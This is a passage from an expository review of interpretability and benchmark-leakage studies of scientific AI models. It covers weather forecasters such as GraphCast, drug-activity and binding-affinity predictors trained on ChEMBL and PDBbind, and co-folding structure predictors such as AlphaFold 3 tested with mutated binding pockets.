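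However, between 6% and 10% of all the features (the paper gives both figures) passed the significance threshold of 0.30, which was set by shuffling the enstrophy values in time. Shuffling is a lenient control because enstrophy in these flows falls as the vortices die out, so any feature that fades during the simulation will correlate with it, whatever the feature represents.

Maps of the features showed that at time step 15, the top features were active in very similar places in two simulations with different viscosities. For example, one feature was active in the columns of fluid moving between the same kind of interfaces in both. By steps 40, 60 and 80, most of the resemblance was gone, and similar-looking vortices no longer activated the same features. The maps for a third simulation showed few coherent patterns at any time.

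Walrus's one-step errors were systematic, though invisible to the eye. The predicted flow had too little energy at medium scales and too much at small ones, and in other settings it was too smooth. In their abstract, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald connect some of these errors to particular features, but in their results section they conclude that the relationship "remains unclear". They did not alter any feature to see whether an error changed, so their evidence about what Walrus contains does not establish what causes its errors. They also say the fading patterns may reflect the limits of analyzing a single layer.

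Fear and colleagues make a stronger claim about the same model in their 2025 paper *Physics Steering*, whose subtitle includes "causal control" of physical concepts. Steering intervenes on a network by adding a chosen direction to its internal activity. It can establish more than a correlation with enstrophy, but the altered flow might still break the equations of motion, so that needs a separate check.

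### A hurricane feature in GraphCast

In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) looked for known physics inside GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the eighth of its 16 layers and found a feature that was active mainly in tropical cyclones. As a cyclone detector, the feature had an F1 score of 0.48, where 1 would mean that it detected every cyclone with no false alarms. The best single unit of the network scored 0.01.

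They then multiplied the feature's activity by factors between 0.5 and 1.5 at every step of a ten-day forecast of Hurricane Ida, which struck the United States in 2021. Larger factors made the hurricane stronger and smaller ones made it weaker. The storm kept roughly the same path and weakened over land at every factor except the largest, which made it intensify out of control.

To find out whether the altered storms were physically possible, MacMillan and Ouellette checked the balance of forces around the eye:

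*g* ∂*Z*/∂*r* = *v*²/*r* + *f v*

The left side is the inward pull from the pressure difference, where *g* is gravity, *Z* the height of a surface of constant pressure and *r* the distance from the eye. The right side is the sum of the centrifugal force on air circling at speed *v* and the Coriolis force, whose strength *f* depends on latitude. For moderate changes to the feature, the wind speed calculated from the pressure field closely matched the forecast's. Mass was also largely conserved, and air pressure largely balanced the weight of the air above.

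This is good evidence that the feature affects GraphCast's forecasts and that pressure and wind respond together, but weaker evidence that the feature is a concept of a hurricane. MacMillan and Ouellette concede that later layers may have corrected the altered activity to produce a normal-looking storm. If so, the balance between pressure and wind would reflect the rest of the network.

They also found features that followed the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, which is neither an input nor an output of GraphCast. But sea ice has a strong yearly cycle. Features from an untrained copy of GraphCast also had daily and yearly cycles, because the weather data do. Other features followed the layout of GraphCast's internal grid and were mostly unrelated to the weather.

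Relying on a single sparse autoencoder can also make a feature look more definite than it is. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five sparse autoencoders for every layer of GraphCast, differing only in their random starting values, and compared the features with 205 real cyclones. At layer 8, the best feature's score for matching cyclone positions ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 across the five. Its lead over the second-best feature ranged from 0.03 to 0.31, so some autoencoders had one clear cyclone feature while others had two that scored almost equally.

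The researchers argue that every run shows the same broad organisation, in which several features track the cyclone's position and a smaller group tracks both position and the shape of the pressure field. Their measure of how many of the top four features tracked both ranged from 1.4 to 2.9, which could fit quite different arrangements. From layer 8 onwards, the best position feature matched the cyclone's position six hours later better than its current position. They note that none of this shows that GraphCast relies on these features.

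Beylich, Tempest and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of AI weather models via intermediate decoding*, avoided having to choose features by turning the network's activity back into weather maps. GraphCast ends with a decoder that converts its last internal state into a forecast. For each earlier state *X*ᵢ, they trained a linear map, *W*ᵢ*X*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ, to put the state into the form the decoder expects, so that the decoder could turn it into a weather map. They did the same for the models Aurora and ArchesWeather.

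In all three models, the large weather patterns settled before the finer ones. The wind in the large patterns was close to geostrophic balance in every layer, meaning that the Coriolis force nearly cancelled the force from pressure differences. Smaller patterns came into balance only in later layers. Some of that balance may come from the decoder, which learned to produce realistic weather maps. Beylich and colleagues found that the input and output stages contribute substantially to the forecast even when all the layers between them are bypassed.

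### Recovering a storm's pressure from satellite images

Finding a feature that roughly follows cyclones is a loose standard. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, set a stricter one. Let *y* be the physical state of a storm, such as its central pressure and maximum wind, and let *z* be a network's internal representation of it. They ask whether

*z* = *A y* + ε

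where *A* is a single matrix that applies to storms of every strength and never merges two different states, and the error ε stays small. If such an *A* exists, some matrix *L* reverses it, and *L z* equals *y* plus a small error. One linear probe should therefore recover the pressure of weak and strong storms alike. Passing this test is necessary for a match with the physical state but does not prove one.

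The TC-Bench benchmark pairs infrared satellite images from 1980 to 2024 with recorded pressures and winds. The models tested, such as DINOv3 and CLIP, are image models that do not forecast weather. The probe's errors were stable for storms with a central pressure of at least 980 hectopascals (hPa). For stronger storms, which have lower pressures, the errors rose sharply in every family of models. Storms at 905 and 915 hPa can look almost identical from above, and the networks represented them almost identically.

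The recovered values also violated the physical relationship between wind speed and latitude. At the same central pressure, a storm near the equator needs faster winds than one farther away, because the Coriolis force is weaker there. The difference between these two wind speeds, as recovered from the networks, was off by about 20% for moderate storms and about 55% for intense ones.

Intense storms are harder to judge from images in any case, so Yao and colleagues tested whether this explained the result. A network trained from scratch to read pressure from the same images made smaller errors on intense storms, so the images did contain usable information. More flexible probes showed the same gap between moderate and intense storms, so restricting the probe to a linear map did not cause the gap. A more common test, training on storms from all but one meteorological agency and testing on storms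 from the remaining one, had given good results and would not have revealed the problem.

### Do correct temperatures lead to correct winds?

One perturbation test for weather models relies on the fact that temperature differences create pressure differences, which drive winds. Jule Charney and colleagues used this link in 1969, when they repeatedly inserted correct temperatures into a physics-based simulation and found that its winds moved towards the correct ones.

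Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, repeated this with four learned models. They let each forecast run for 30 days, by which time its errors had stopped growing, and then overwrote its temperatures with correct ones every six hours for another 30 days. In other runs they inserted winds. They report the following impact on the variables they had not inserted:

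| Model | Impact on the other variables |
|---|---|
| Prithvi WxC | 52.2% |
| Aurora | 46.2% |
| FourCastNet V2 | 42.6% |
| GraphCast | 20.5% |

GraphCast's low score seems inconsistent with the hurricane experiment, in which its winds and pressures stayed in balance. The researchers had to leave out the top 11 of its 37 atmospheric levels because inserting correct temperatures at all of them made its forecast unstable. This doesn't prove that its physics is bad, because the mathematical guarantee that Diggikar and colleagues cite covers gradual correction, not abrupt overwriting. The ranking is also rough, since Prithvi WxC used a different reconstruction of past weather and different atmospheric levels from the other models.

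Other researchers have tried conditions further from the training data. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) describes a test that placed a patch of swell on an otherwise calm ocean. The model, AIFS Waves, reproduced key features of how waves travel. In *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026), researchers warmed the sea surface by 2 and 4 °C in several climate models. Physics predicts that land will warm more than the sea. NeuralGCM-HRD and DLESyM came fairly close to a physics-based model in reproducing this difference, but ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen did not reproduce the extra warming over land.

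### Small disturbances and forecasts of the past

In the real atmosphere, tiny errors at small scales grow very quickly and spread to larger ones. Each further reduction in the initial error therefore extends a forecast by less, which meteorologists call the butterfly effect. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) started learned models from many slightly different states and measured how fast the winds diverged. The smallest disturbances grew by orders of magnitude within a day or two in physics-based simulations, but they grew slowly in the learned models, at a rate that did not depend on their size.

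The researchers also trained a network to predict earlier weather from later weather. Running a physics-based simulation backwards fails quickly because friction and mixing, which smooth out small errors in a forward run, amplify them. The backward network stayed accurate for 6.5 days, compared with 9.1 days for an identical network predicting forwards.

Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace both oddities to the training data, which leave out fast, small-scale motion. They tested this on a set of equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained on only the slow variables, at long intervals, behaved like the weather models. One trained on all the variables at every step behaved much more like the equations: disturbances grew fast, and it could not be run backwards. However, its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. As with the orbit networks, the model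 with more realistic physics predicted less accurately.

The weather model Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that steps 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect. In the one-hour version, small disturbances grew much as they do in a physics-based model, but useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days. This evidence is harder to interpret because the one-hour version takes 24 steps to cover a day, so its errors have more chances to accumulate. It also produced too much variation at the smallest scales, and its disturbances did not necessarily grow fastest where it was raining, whereas those in physics-based models do. Some of the apparent butterfly effect may therefore be ordinary instability.

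### Records and extreme storms

The dispute over extremes began with a test by Zhang and colleagues, summarised in *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026). GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi underestimated how often heat, cold and wind records would be broken and by how much, and their errors grew with the size of the record. ECMWF's physics-based forecast did better. Zhang and colleagues concluded that learned models are structurally limited in predicting unprecedented weather.

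Van Velthoven and colleagues reply that an ideal forecast could fail this test. Each of the three models gives a single forecast, and training that penalises squared error makes this forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 41 °C and tomorrow will be either 38 °C or 42 °C, with equal probability. The best forecast under squared error is 40 °C, which is below the record and 2 °C too low if the record is broken. If the possibilities are 36 °C and 44 °C, the best forecast is still 40 °C, which is 4 °C too low if the record is broken. The error grows with the size of the new record even though the forecaster knows the probabilities exactly.

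Newer models avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of possible forecasts. Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four of them (ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast, WeatherNext 2 and GenCast-mini) with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on heat, cold and wind records set over land in 2022. The learned ensembles scored better for heat and cold at almost every lead time and record size. For wind, their advantage shrank with larger records and longer lead times.

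Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, found the same for heat. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. But a standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based figure to 9–16%, so a low miss rate does not require better physics. The learned models still predicted the probability of a record better than the corrected ensemble did. For forecasts three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the uncorrected ensemble by 24% on a standard score, while the statistical correction improved on it by 14%.

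Van Velthoven and colleagues found that the physics-based ensemble predicted large heat records too often, while Wessel and colleagues found that it predicted records too rarely. The reason may be that the two studies relied mainly on different reconstructions of past weather. Van Velthoven and colleagues showed that, for single-answer models, this choice alone can reverse a ranking. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) attributes most of the conflict over single-answer models to the choice of score, specifically whether it penalizes missed records or false alarms more heavily, and finds that all the models contain similar amounts of information. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) finds that GraphCast and FuXi have an advantage in most settings once each model's forecasts have been statistically adjusted.

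*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the learned model FGN predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than ECMWF's ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025. But FGN and another learned model, GenCast, predicted peak winds that were too weak, while ECMWF's ensemble was closer. The learned models were first trained on ERA5, which underestimates cyclone winds, so they may have learned the error from that data. Once the researchers allowed for the difference in strength, the models' winds and pressures still varied together much as they do in the reference data.

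Predicting a local record is also an easier test than it sounds, because weather that is new to one place may have occurred elsewhere in the training data. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite evidence that learned models can use similar events from other regions. They also cite failures on "gray swans", extremes with no precedent in the training data, and suggest that the missing small-scale physics may be partly responsible. Beating a physics-based ensemble on the records of 2022 therefore does not show how well a learned model would predict a cyclone stronger than any in its training data.

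## Drug-activity models that recognise the chemist or the molecule

Researchers could search orbit and weather models for known physics because physicists already knew the laws. Chemists have no comparably simple formula for how strongly a molecule will bind to a protein, so researchers have mostly studied what drug models rely on by testing whether something other than chemistry could produce the same score.

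Most drugs are small molecules (ligands) that attach to a protein (the target) and change what it does, for example by blocking an enzyme. Some models predict activity, meaning whether a molecule affects a protein at a low enough concentration to be interesting, usually from the molecule's structure and the protein's name. Others predict binding affinity, meaning how strongly the molecule binds, often from a three-dimensional structure of the two together. A reliable model of either kind would let a laboratory screen molecules on a computer before making any of them.

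Much of the training data comes from ChEMBL, a public database of activity measurements from the scientific literature. Nobody designed these measurements as a fair sample of chemistry. A laboratory picks a target, finds a promising scaffold (the molecule's core of rings and the links between them), makes many variants and publishes them. It often returns to the same targets and scaffolds in its next project. Owl Posting's *The ML drug discovery startup trying really, really hard to not cheat* describes public data as the remains of decades of drug programmes and academic curiosity.

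A model can do better than guessing by recognising which laboratory a molecule came from. Suppose one laboratory has published 100 molecules aimed at a particular enzyme, and 60 are active. Other laboratories have tested 100 of their own molecules on the same enzyme, mainly to rule out side effects, and 10 are active. A model that recognises only the first laboratory's style can rank that laboratory's molecules above the rest. It will then have an AUROC, a common performance score, of 0.77, which means it places a random active molecule above a random inactive one 77% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. But the model can't help a chemist in the first laboratory choose which of ten new variants to make, because it gives all ten the same score.

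### Predicting activity from the chemist

At a meeting, an experienced chemist glanced at some compounds and attributed one to the chemist Stuart Schreiber. *Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) tested whether a model could also recognise the chemist behind a compound, and whether that would be enough to predict the compound's activity.

They linked the measurements in ChEMBL to the papers that reported them and labelled each molecule with all of its paper's authors. They kept the 1,815 authors with more than 30 papers and more than 600 molecules, presumably mostly heads of laboratories. The labels are rough because some authors are biologists who never designed a molecule, and one label may cover several people, since the researchers identified authors by surname and initials.

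They then trained a classifier to guess the author from a molecule's fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that record which small groups of neighbouring atoms the molecule contains. No scaffold appeared in both the training and test sets. The classifier's first guess was an author of the paper reporting the molecule for 27% of the test molecules, and its top five guesses included one for 60%. Always guessing the five most common authors would have succeeded for 0.15%. Some chemists were especially easy to recognise, such as Carrie Haskell-Luevano, whose papers describe large ring-shaped molecules that are rare elsewhere in ChEMBL. The first guess was right for 75.5% of her test molecules.

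A second model predicted activity from the protein's identifier and the classifier's 1,815 author probabilities, without the fingerprint. "Active" meant having an effect at a concentration of one micromolar or less, which was true of about a quarter of the molecule–protein pairs. Blevins and Quigley trained the same type of model on other inputs for comparison, and averaged the results over five ways of dividing the scaffolds:

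| Inputs | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None (random guessing) | 0.500 | 0.249 |
| Protein and molecular weight | 0.517 | 0.288 |
| Protein and author probabilities | 0.652 | 0.399 |
| Protein and fingerprint | 0.656 | 0.430 |
| Protein, author probabilities and fingerprint | 0.658 | 0.415 |

Average precision gives more weight to the top of the ranking, which matters to a laboratory that can test only a few molecules. The fingerprint model scored somewhat higher on this measure, but the gap between the two models' mean scores was smaller than the variation in each model's scores from one split of the data to another.

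The AUROCs are nearly equal, so a score of about 0.65 on this benchmark is not evidence that a model has learned more chemistry than the author probabilities contain. The fingerprint model could still have reached that score without recognising authors. It was also deliberately simple, and a better model might find chemistry that the author probabilities leave out.

The author model still had indirect access to the molecule's structure, because the classifier calculated the author probabilities from it. Blevins and Quigley trained probes to recover parts of a fingerprint from these probabilities, and the probes' median AUROC was around 0.9. They infer that published molecules fall into a narrow range of chemists' styles. But the author model could also have used the 1,815 probabilities as an approximate fingerprint and learned ordinary chemistry from them. Replacing the authors with 1,815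 arbitrary groups of similar molecules would help to distinguish these explanations. If the model performed equally well with those groups, its performance would not depend on authorship.

The names of the people who reported a molecule contain no information about its structure, so they make a cleaner test. Jablonka, whose work on materials built on this idea, tried it on a class of light-emitting molecules used in displays. A model given the real authors, journal and year predicted the emission wavelength about as well as one given guesses of those details based on the molecule's structure. Both did better than always predicting the average but worse than a model given the full chemical description, so bibliographic information helped in its own right. Jablonka also got an intermediate result when predicting whether metal–organic frameworks survive the removal of solvent, with the model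 using guessed bibliographic information right 65.5% of the time. Jablonka split the data at random in these tests, so materials from one paper could appear in both the training and test sets, which would help any model that recognised the source.

### Testing on unfamiliar chemists and molecules

Blevins and Quigley propose author-disjoint splits, in which no author has molecules in both the training and test sets, but they report no scores for such a split. A lower score would be hard to interpret, because new authors also bring new scaffolds and targets, which could make prediction harder even for a model that had learned real chemistry. A fair comparison would need a second test set with equally unfamiliar chemistry from authors in the training data.

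They also recommend that dataset makers record each measurement's source, and that researchers report how well a model does when given only the source and the target. This test takes little effort and would have revealed the problem in ChEMBL much earlier.

Blevins and Quigley co-founded Leash Bio, a company that trains drug models on binding data it produces itself, so they have a commercial interest in showing that public data are flawed. They have released their code and processed data, which lets others check the result.

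Leash's data also allow a stricter test, because the company assembles its molecules from interchangeable building blocks and can control which blocks appear in training. In 2024 it held a public competition with binding results for 133 million molecules and three proteins. The hardest part of the test used molecules whose cores, building blocks and attachment chemistry differed from those in the training data. According to Owl Posting, the winning entry did no better than chance on these molecules. Owl Posting also raises the objection that 133 million molecules made in similar ways may cover less chemistry than a much smaller but more varied public collection.

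The choice of test also affected which model looked best. Leash compared its own neural network, Hermes, with a simpler model made of decision trees. The simpler model did better on almost every test in which the training and test molecules shared scaffolds or building blocks, but Hermes did better when they shared none and the blocks were also chemically dissimilar. This strict separation shrinks the training set, because keeping 70% of the blocks at each of three positions leaves only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about a third, of the molecules for training.

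### Remembering the ligand

Models given a three-dimensional structure of the protein and its ligand have more information, but they may not use it. In *Learning characteristics of graph neural networks predicting protein–ligand affinities*, Mastropietro, Pasculli and Bajorath (2023) examined six networks that predict affinity from a graph. The graph's nodes are parts of the protein and the ligand, and its edges connect nodes within the protein, within the ligand, or between the two. A network that had learned how binding works should rely heavily on the edges between protein and ligand, called interaction edges.

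The researchers used two attribution methods. *Explainable artificial intelligence reveals divergent learning* explains the difference between them: EdgeSHAPer estimates how much each edge raises or lowers the prediction, while GNNExplainer looks for a small part of the graph that carries most of the information behind it. For each prediction, Mastropietro and colleagues took the 25 edges that mattered most and counted how many were of each kind. The paper's supplement gives these averages, with GNNExplainer's figures in brackets:

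| Network | Ligand edges | Interaction edges | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 70% (51%) | 23% (41%) | 1.28 |
| GAT | 66% (64%) | 23% (29%) | 1.23 |
| GIN | 60% (69%) | 25% (24%) | 1.37 |
| GINE | 62% (71%) | 28% (25%) | 1.40 |
| GraphSAGE | 69% (62%) | 21% (30%) | 1.23 |
| GC-GNN | 45% (43%) | 44% (51%) | 1.35 |

The errors are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the predicted binding strength is wrong by a factor of ten. GC-GNN relied on interaction edges the most by both methods, but three of the other networks had smaller errors. As with the orbit models, someone who chose the most accurate network would not have chosen the one that seemed to rely most on the right information.

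Mastropietro and colleagues conclude that the networks largely memorised ligands, but that some relied more on interactions when predicting strong binding. For GC-GNN, the share of interaction edges rose from 34% for weak binders to 52% for strong ones according to EdgeSHAPer, and from 41% to 58% according to GNNExplainer. For GIN, the share rose from 17% to 30% according to EdgeSHAPer, but did not rise according to GNNExplainer.

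Bajorath explains in the University of Bonn's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) that the networks relied mainly on memorised binding data from chemically similar molecules, whatever the target protein. Attribution alone is weak evidence for this, because large scores on the ligand's edges show which part of the input mattered but not how the network used it. The network might have used memorised data from a similar molecule or applied a general rule, such as that larger molecules tend to bind more strongly. A more direct test for memorisation is to remove similar molecules from the training data and measure how much accuracy falls.

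### Near-copies in the test set

Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, did this for the most widely used affinity data. Researchers usually train on PDBbind, a collection of 19,443 protein–ligand structures with measured affinities, and test on the CASF benchmark, whose 2016 version has 285 structures. The training set excludes the benchmark's structures but may include very similar ones, which would be leakage.

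Comparing the proteins' sequences would have missed some of these. One test protein shares only 53% of its sequence with a training protein, but the pockets where their ligands bind are identical. Graber and colleagues therefore compared the three-dimensional structures. They removed a training example if it met all three of these conditions for any test example:

- TM > 0.8
- *T* + (1 − *d*) > 0.8
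- |Δp*K*| ≤ 1

TM measures how similar the two proteins' shapes are, and *T* how similar the ligands' chemical fingerprints are; each is 1 for a perfect match. *d* is how far apart the ligands lie once the proteins are superimposed, and Δp*K* is the difference in affinity, in powers of ten. Under the second condition, ligands with less similar fingerprints can still count as similar if their positions match closely. For example, two ligands with *T* = 0.4 count as similar if *d* is 0.5, but not if it is 0.7.

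The search found nearly 600 close matches, which involved 49% of the test structures. Graber and colleagues removed the training examples in these matches, as well as those whose ligands were nearly identical to a test ligand and had a similar affinity. These two steps removed only 4% of the training data. The team removed another 7.8% that closely resembled other training examples, and called the result CleanSplit.

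They first measured how well memory alone could predict affinity. For each test structure, they found the five most similar training structures and averaged their affinities. These averages had a correlation of 0.716 with the measured values. When they matched structures by ligand alone, the correlation was 0.707, so ignoring the protein made almost no difference. On CleanSplit, the two correlations fell to 0.653 and 0.625.

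They then tried to retrain the best published networks, but most lacked usable code, instructions or public data. They succeeded with two, Pafnucy and GenScore, and also built their own network, GEMS. The errors below are again in powers of ten:

| Method | Trained on PDBbind | Trained on CleanSplit |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five most similar structures | 1.517 | 1.648 |
| Average of the five most similar ligands | 1.539 | 1.711 |
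| Pafnucy | 1.046 | 1.484 |
| GEMS | 1.223 | 1.308 |
| GEMS without the protein | 1.424 | 1.572 |

Pafnucy's typical error grew from a factor of 11 to a factor of 30, close to the error from averaging similar structures without any learning. GenScore's error increased much less, to 1.362. Pafnucy was more accurate than GEMS on the original data but less accurate on CleanSplit, so leakage had changed which network looked better.

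The way Graber and colleagues cleaned the data may exaggerate the drop. They removed training examples that closely resembled a test example and had a similar affinity, but kept those with a very different affinity, because such pairs can teach a model how a small change in a molecule alters its binding. The close matches that remain therefore mislead a model that relies on memory. Removing every close match, whatever its affinity, would show how much of the drop this explains.

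GEMS held up best, although its makers also designed the test. Its first version did much worse on CleanSplit, and they substantially improved the design before it reached an error of 1.308. If they used the benchmark scores to guide those changes, the final score somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Better evidence comes from the 144 test structures that had no close match even in the original training data. On these, GEMS had an error of 1.483 after training on PDBbind and 1.367 after training on CleanSplit. Its error fell with less training data, as one would expect if the near-duplicates had encouraged memorisation.

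The researchers also removed the protein from the input. GEMS trained on PDBbind still predicted affinity better than AutoDock Vina, a conventional program that scores how well a molecule fits a protein, so a good score on the original benchmark did not require any information about the protein. After training on CleanSplit, removing the protein raised the error from 1.308 to 1.572. This shows that GEMS uses the protein. Graber and colleagues take it as evidence that GEMS understands protein–ligand interactions, but a model could instead exploit the fact that some proteins bind their ligands more tightly than others on average, without considering how the two fit together. The researchers could test for this by keeping the protein but scrambling its contacts with the ligand.

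### Making deprived baselines routine

Averaging the affinities of similar ligands and predicting activity from author probabilities are both deprived baselines. *AI for Drug Discovery Models Often Do Not Learn as Expected* (2026), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls them misaligned baselines and argues that they should be standard practice in the field. The term covers models that receive only part of the information, models with heavily altered inputs, and simple rules of thumb.

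The history of drug-discovery benchmarks supports the proposal. In DUD-E, an older benchmark, models must distinguish active molecules from decoys. *Please Stop Fishing* shows that the active molecules resemble one another and differ from the decoys, so a simple model can identify them almost perfectly without learning how they bind. Other researchers created LIT-PCBA partly to avoid such problems. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) then found leakage in LIT-PCBA serious enough to undermine nearly all the published results. A baseline that only memorised examples matched or beat deep networks.

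A baseline denied most of the relevant information can also show which methods a benchmark is suitable for testing. Mahale (2026), in *This Week In Cheminformatics*, summarises a study by Gutermuth and colleagues, who built two benchmarks from pairs of ligands that bind in the same pocket and were measured in the same assay, with one at least ten times as potent as the other. None of the conventional docking programs they tested was significantly better at picking the stronger ligand than a baseline based on molecular weight. Boltz-2, a newer network that predicts both structure and affinity, did better, but a model that only looked up the most similar molecules in the same ChEMBL data did better still. Mahale concludes that the benchmarks are probably unsuitable for machine-learning models but remain useful for physics-based methods, which can't memorise ChEMBL. The result shows that memory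 would be enough to get Boltz-2's score, but it doesn't prove that Boltz-2 relies on memory.

Leakage and labelling errors are widespread. Chemistry World's *Benchmark flaws may be distorting AI drug-discovery leaderboards* reports on an audit of 51 drug-discovery datasets, which found problems in many of the most popular benchmarks, including conflicting labels and overlap between training and test data. These problems can change which algorithm appears to work best. *Monroe* (2026), which introduces a model for predicting molecular properties, lists similar faults in TDC, one of the collections it uses for evaluation. They include duplicate molecules with conflicting labels, results pooled from laboratories with different experimental conditions, and different cut-offs for what counts as active. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026)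 describes invalid chemical structures and missing information about molecules' three-dimensional arrangement in MoleculeNet, another standard collection.

These faults affect model rankings differently. If a molecule appears twice in a test set with opposite labels, any model that answers consistently is right once and wrong once, so every model's accuracy suffers equally. If a molecule has only one label in the test set and also appears in the training data, models that memorise more gain an advantage when the two labels match and are at a disadvantage when they conflict.

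Researchers can still use a corrected benchmark incorrectly. MassSpecGym tests whether models can identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* found evaluation problems in at least 17 of the 26 papers that reported results on the benchmark in its first year. Some problems involved leakage or shortcuts, while others came from software bugs or different ways of calculating the score.

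## Structure predictors tested with destroyed binding sites

An affinity network like those of Graber and colleagues starts from a known structure of a protein with its ligand. A co-folding model predicts that structure from the protein's amino acid sequence and the ligand's chemical formula, placing all the atoms of both together. AlphaFold 3 is the best known of these models. Others are RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Boltz-2.

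Most of these predictors first search databases for related proteins and align their sequences, because amino acids that have changed together during evolution are often close together in the folded protein. One part of the network, the trunk, combines this alignment with the protein's sequence and the ligand's formula. The diffusion module then starts from randomly placed atoms and moves them step by step into a structure. The model also outputs a confidence score for the structure, usually from 0 to 100.

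A ligand's pose is its position and orientation in the protein. Researchers usually count a predicted pose as correct if its atoms are, on average, within 2 ångströms (Å) of their experimental positions. Two ångströms is slightly more than the length of a typical chemical bond. On a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 gets about 81% of poses right without being told where the pocket is, compared with 38% for the best earlier network.

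A few kinds of force hold a ligand in its pocket. Opposite charges attract, and hydrogen bonds form between certain polar groups. Oily groups tend to cluster away from water. Atoms also repel each other strongly when too close, so the ligand has to fit. Many of these interactions involve the protein's side chains, the parts that differ between amino acids, rather than the backbone that links them. For example, positively charged side chains often hold the energy-carrying molecule ATP by its tail of three negatively charged phosphate groups. If a model's predictions depend on these forces, changing the side chains should change the pose.

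### Removing, packing and inverting a pocket

In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) ran a perturbation test on CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP. They identified the 11 amino acids whose side chains come within 3.5 Å of the ATP, changed all 11 in three different ways, and ran AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 on the altered sequences.

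In the "removal" test, every one of the 11 became glycine, whose side chain is a single hydrogen atom. In "packing", they all became phenylalanine, which has a bulky, oily ring. In "inversion", each became an amino acid very different from the original, as measured by

*d* = √[(Δ*p*/σₚ)² + (Δ*v*/σᵥ)²]

where Δ*p* and Δ*v* are the differences in polarity and volume, and σₚ and σᵥ put the two on a common scale. Lysine, which is positively charged, became glycine, and the small, negatively charged aspartate became tryptophan, the bulkiest amino acid.

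The researchers also simulated the forces between the atoms, to estimate how often ATP would really stay in its original pose:

| Change to the pocket | Expected effect | ATP in its original pose in the simulations | What the four models predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ATP binds | 61% | ATP in the pocket, with errors from 0.2 Å (AlphaFold 3) to 2.2 Å (RoseTTAFold All-Atom) |
| Removal | Most of the attraction disappears, but the pocket stays open | 42% | Much the same pose in all four |
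| Packing | The rings fill the pocket and force ATP out | 0% | ATP still fully inside for RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1; moved by the other two, but still drawn to the pocket |
| Inversion | Shape and chemistry no longer suit ATP | 0% | ATP still in the pocket, in a similar pose |

The removal test is much weaker evidence against the models than the packing and inversion tests. In the simulations, ATP stayed in place 42% of the time even without the side chains, because it could still touch the backbone and nothing blocked its way. A model that leaves ATP where it was may therefore be right. Several predictions in the packing and inversion tests contained overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible whether or not ATP binds.

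After inversion, Boltz-1 and Chai-1 placed the flat ring system of ATP against one of the new tryptophans, which is a favourable contact. They seem to have adjusted the details to the local chemistry while still putting ATP in the usual pocket.

All four models had trained on the structure of CDK2 with ATP and might have recalled it, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1, another enzyme, with an inhibitor bound in its ATP pocket. None of the models had trained on this structure. Three of them kept the inhibitor close to its original pose after each of the three changes, while RoseTTAFold All-Atom misplaced it even in the unchanged protein. The three models could not have recalled that exact complex. But MEK1 and CDK2 are both kinases, a large family with similar ATP pockets, so the models had trained on many other ligands in the corresponding place.

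The researchers then ran AlphaFold 3 on all 285 complexes in CASF-2016, the affinity benchmark that Graber and colleagues had found to overlap with the training set usually paired with it. For the unchanged proteins, 78% of the poses that AlphaFold 3 predicted with confidence above 80 were correct. After the researchers destroyed the pocket, AlphaFold 3 still placed 42–52% of the ligands in their original pose, depending on the kind of mutation. The mutations therefore changed the predicted pose for roughly a third to a half of the ligands that AlphaFold 3 had placed correctly.

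Masters and colleagues found no correlation between how often a protein appeared in AlphaFold 3's training data and how much the model's prediction changed when the binding site was destroyed. If the model were simply memorising, its predictions should have changed least for the most common proteins. The protein's family and the ligand's size and polarity did not predict the change either.

Masters and colleagues also ran tests that changed the ligand instead of the protein. Glucose binds to the enzyme glucose dehydrogenase mainly through hydrogen bonds, and each added methyl group removes one chance to form them and takes up more space. In their simulations, glucose stayed bound 91% of the time with no methyl groups, 81% with one, 6% with two and never with three or more. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the ligand out gradually as methyl groups were added, and Boltz-1 kept it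 near the pocket even when it was fully methylated. Chai-1 expelled it after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but it came too early by the standard of their simulations, in which glucose with one methyl group usually stayed bound.

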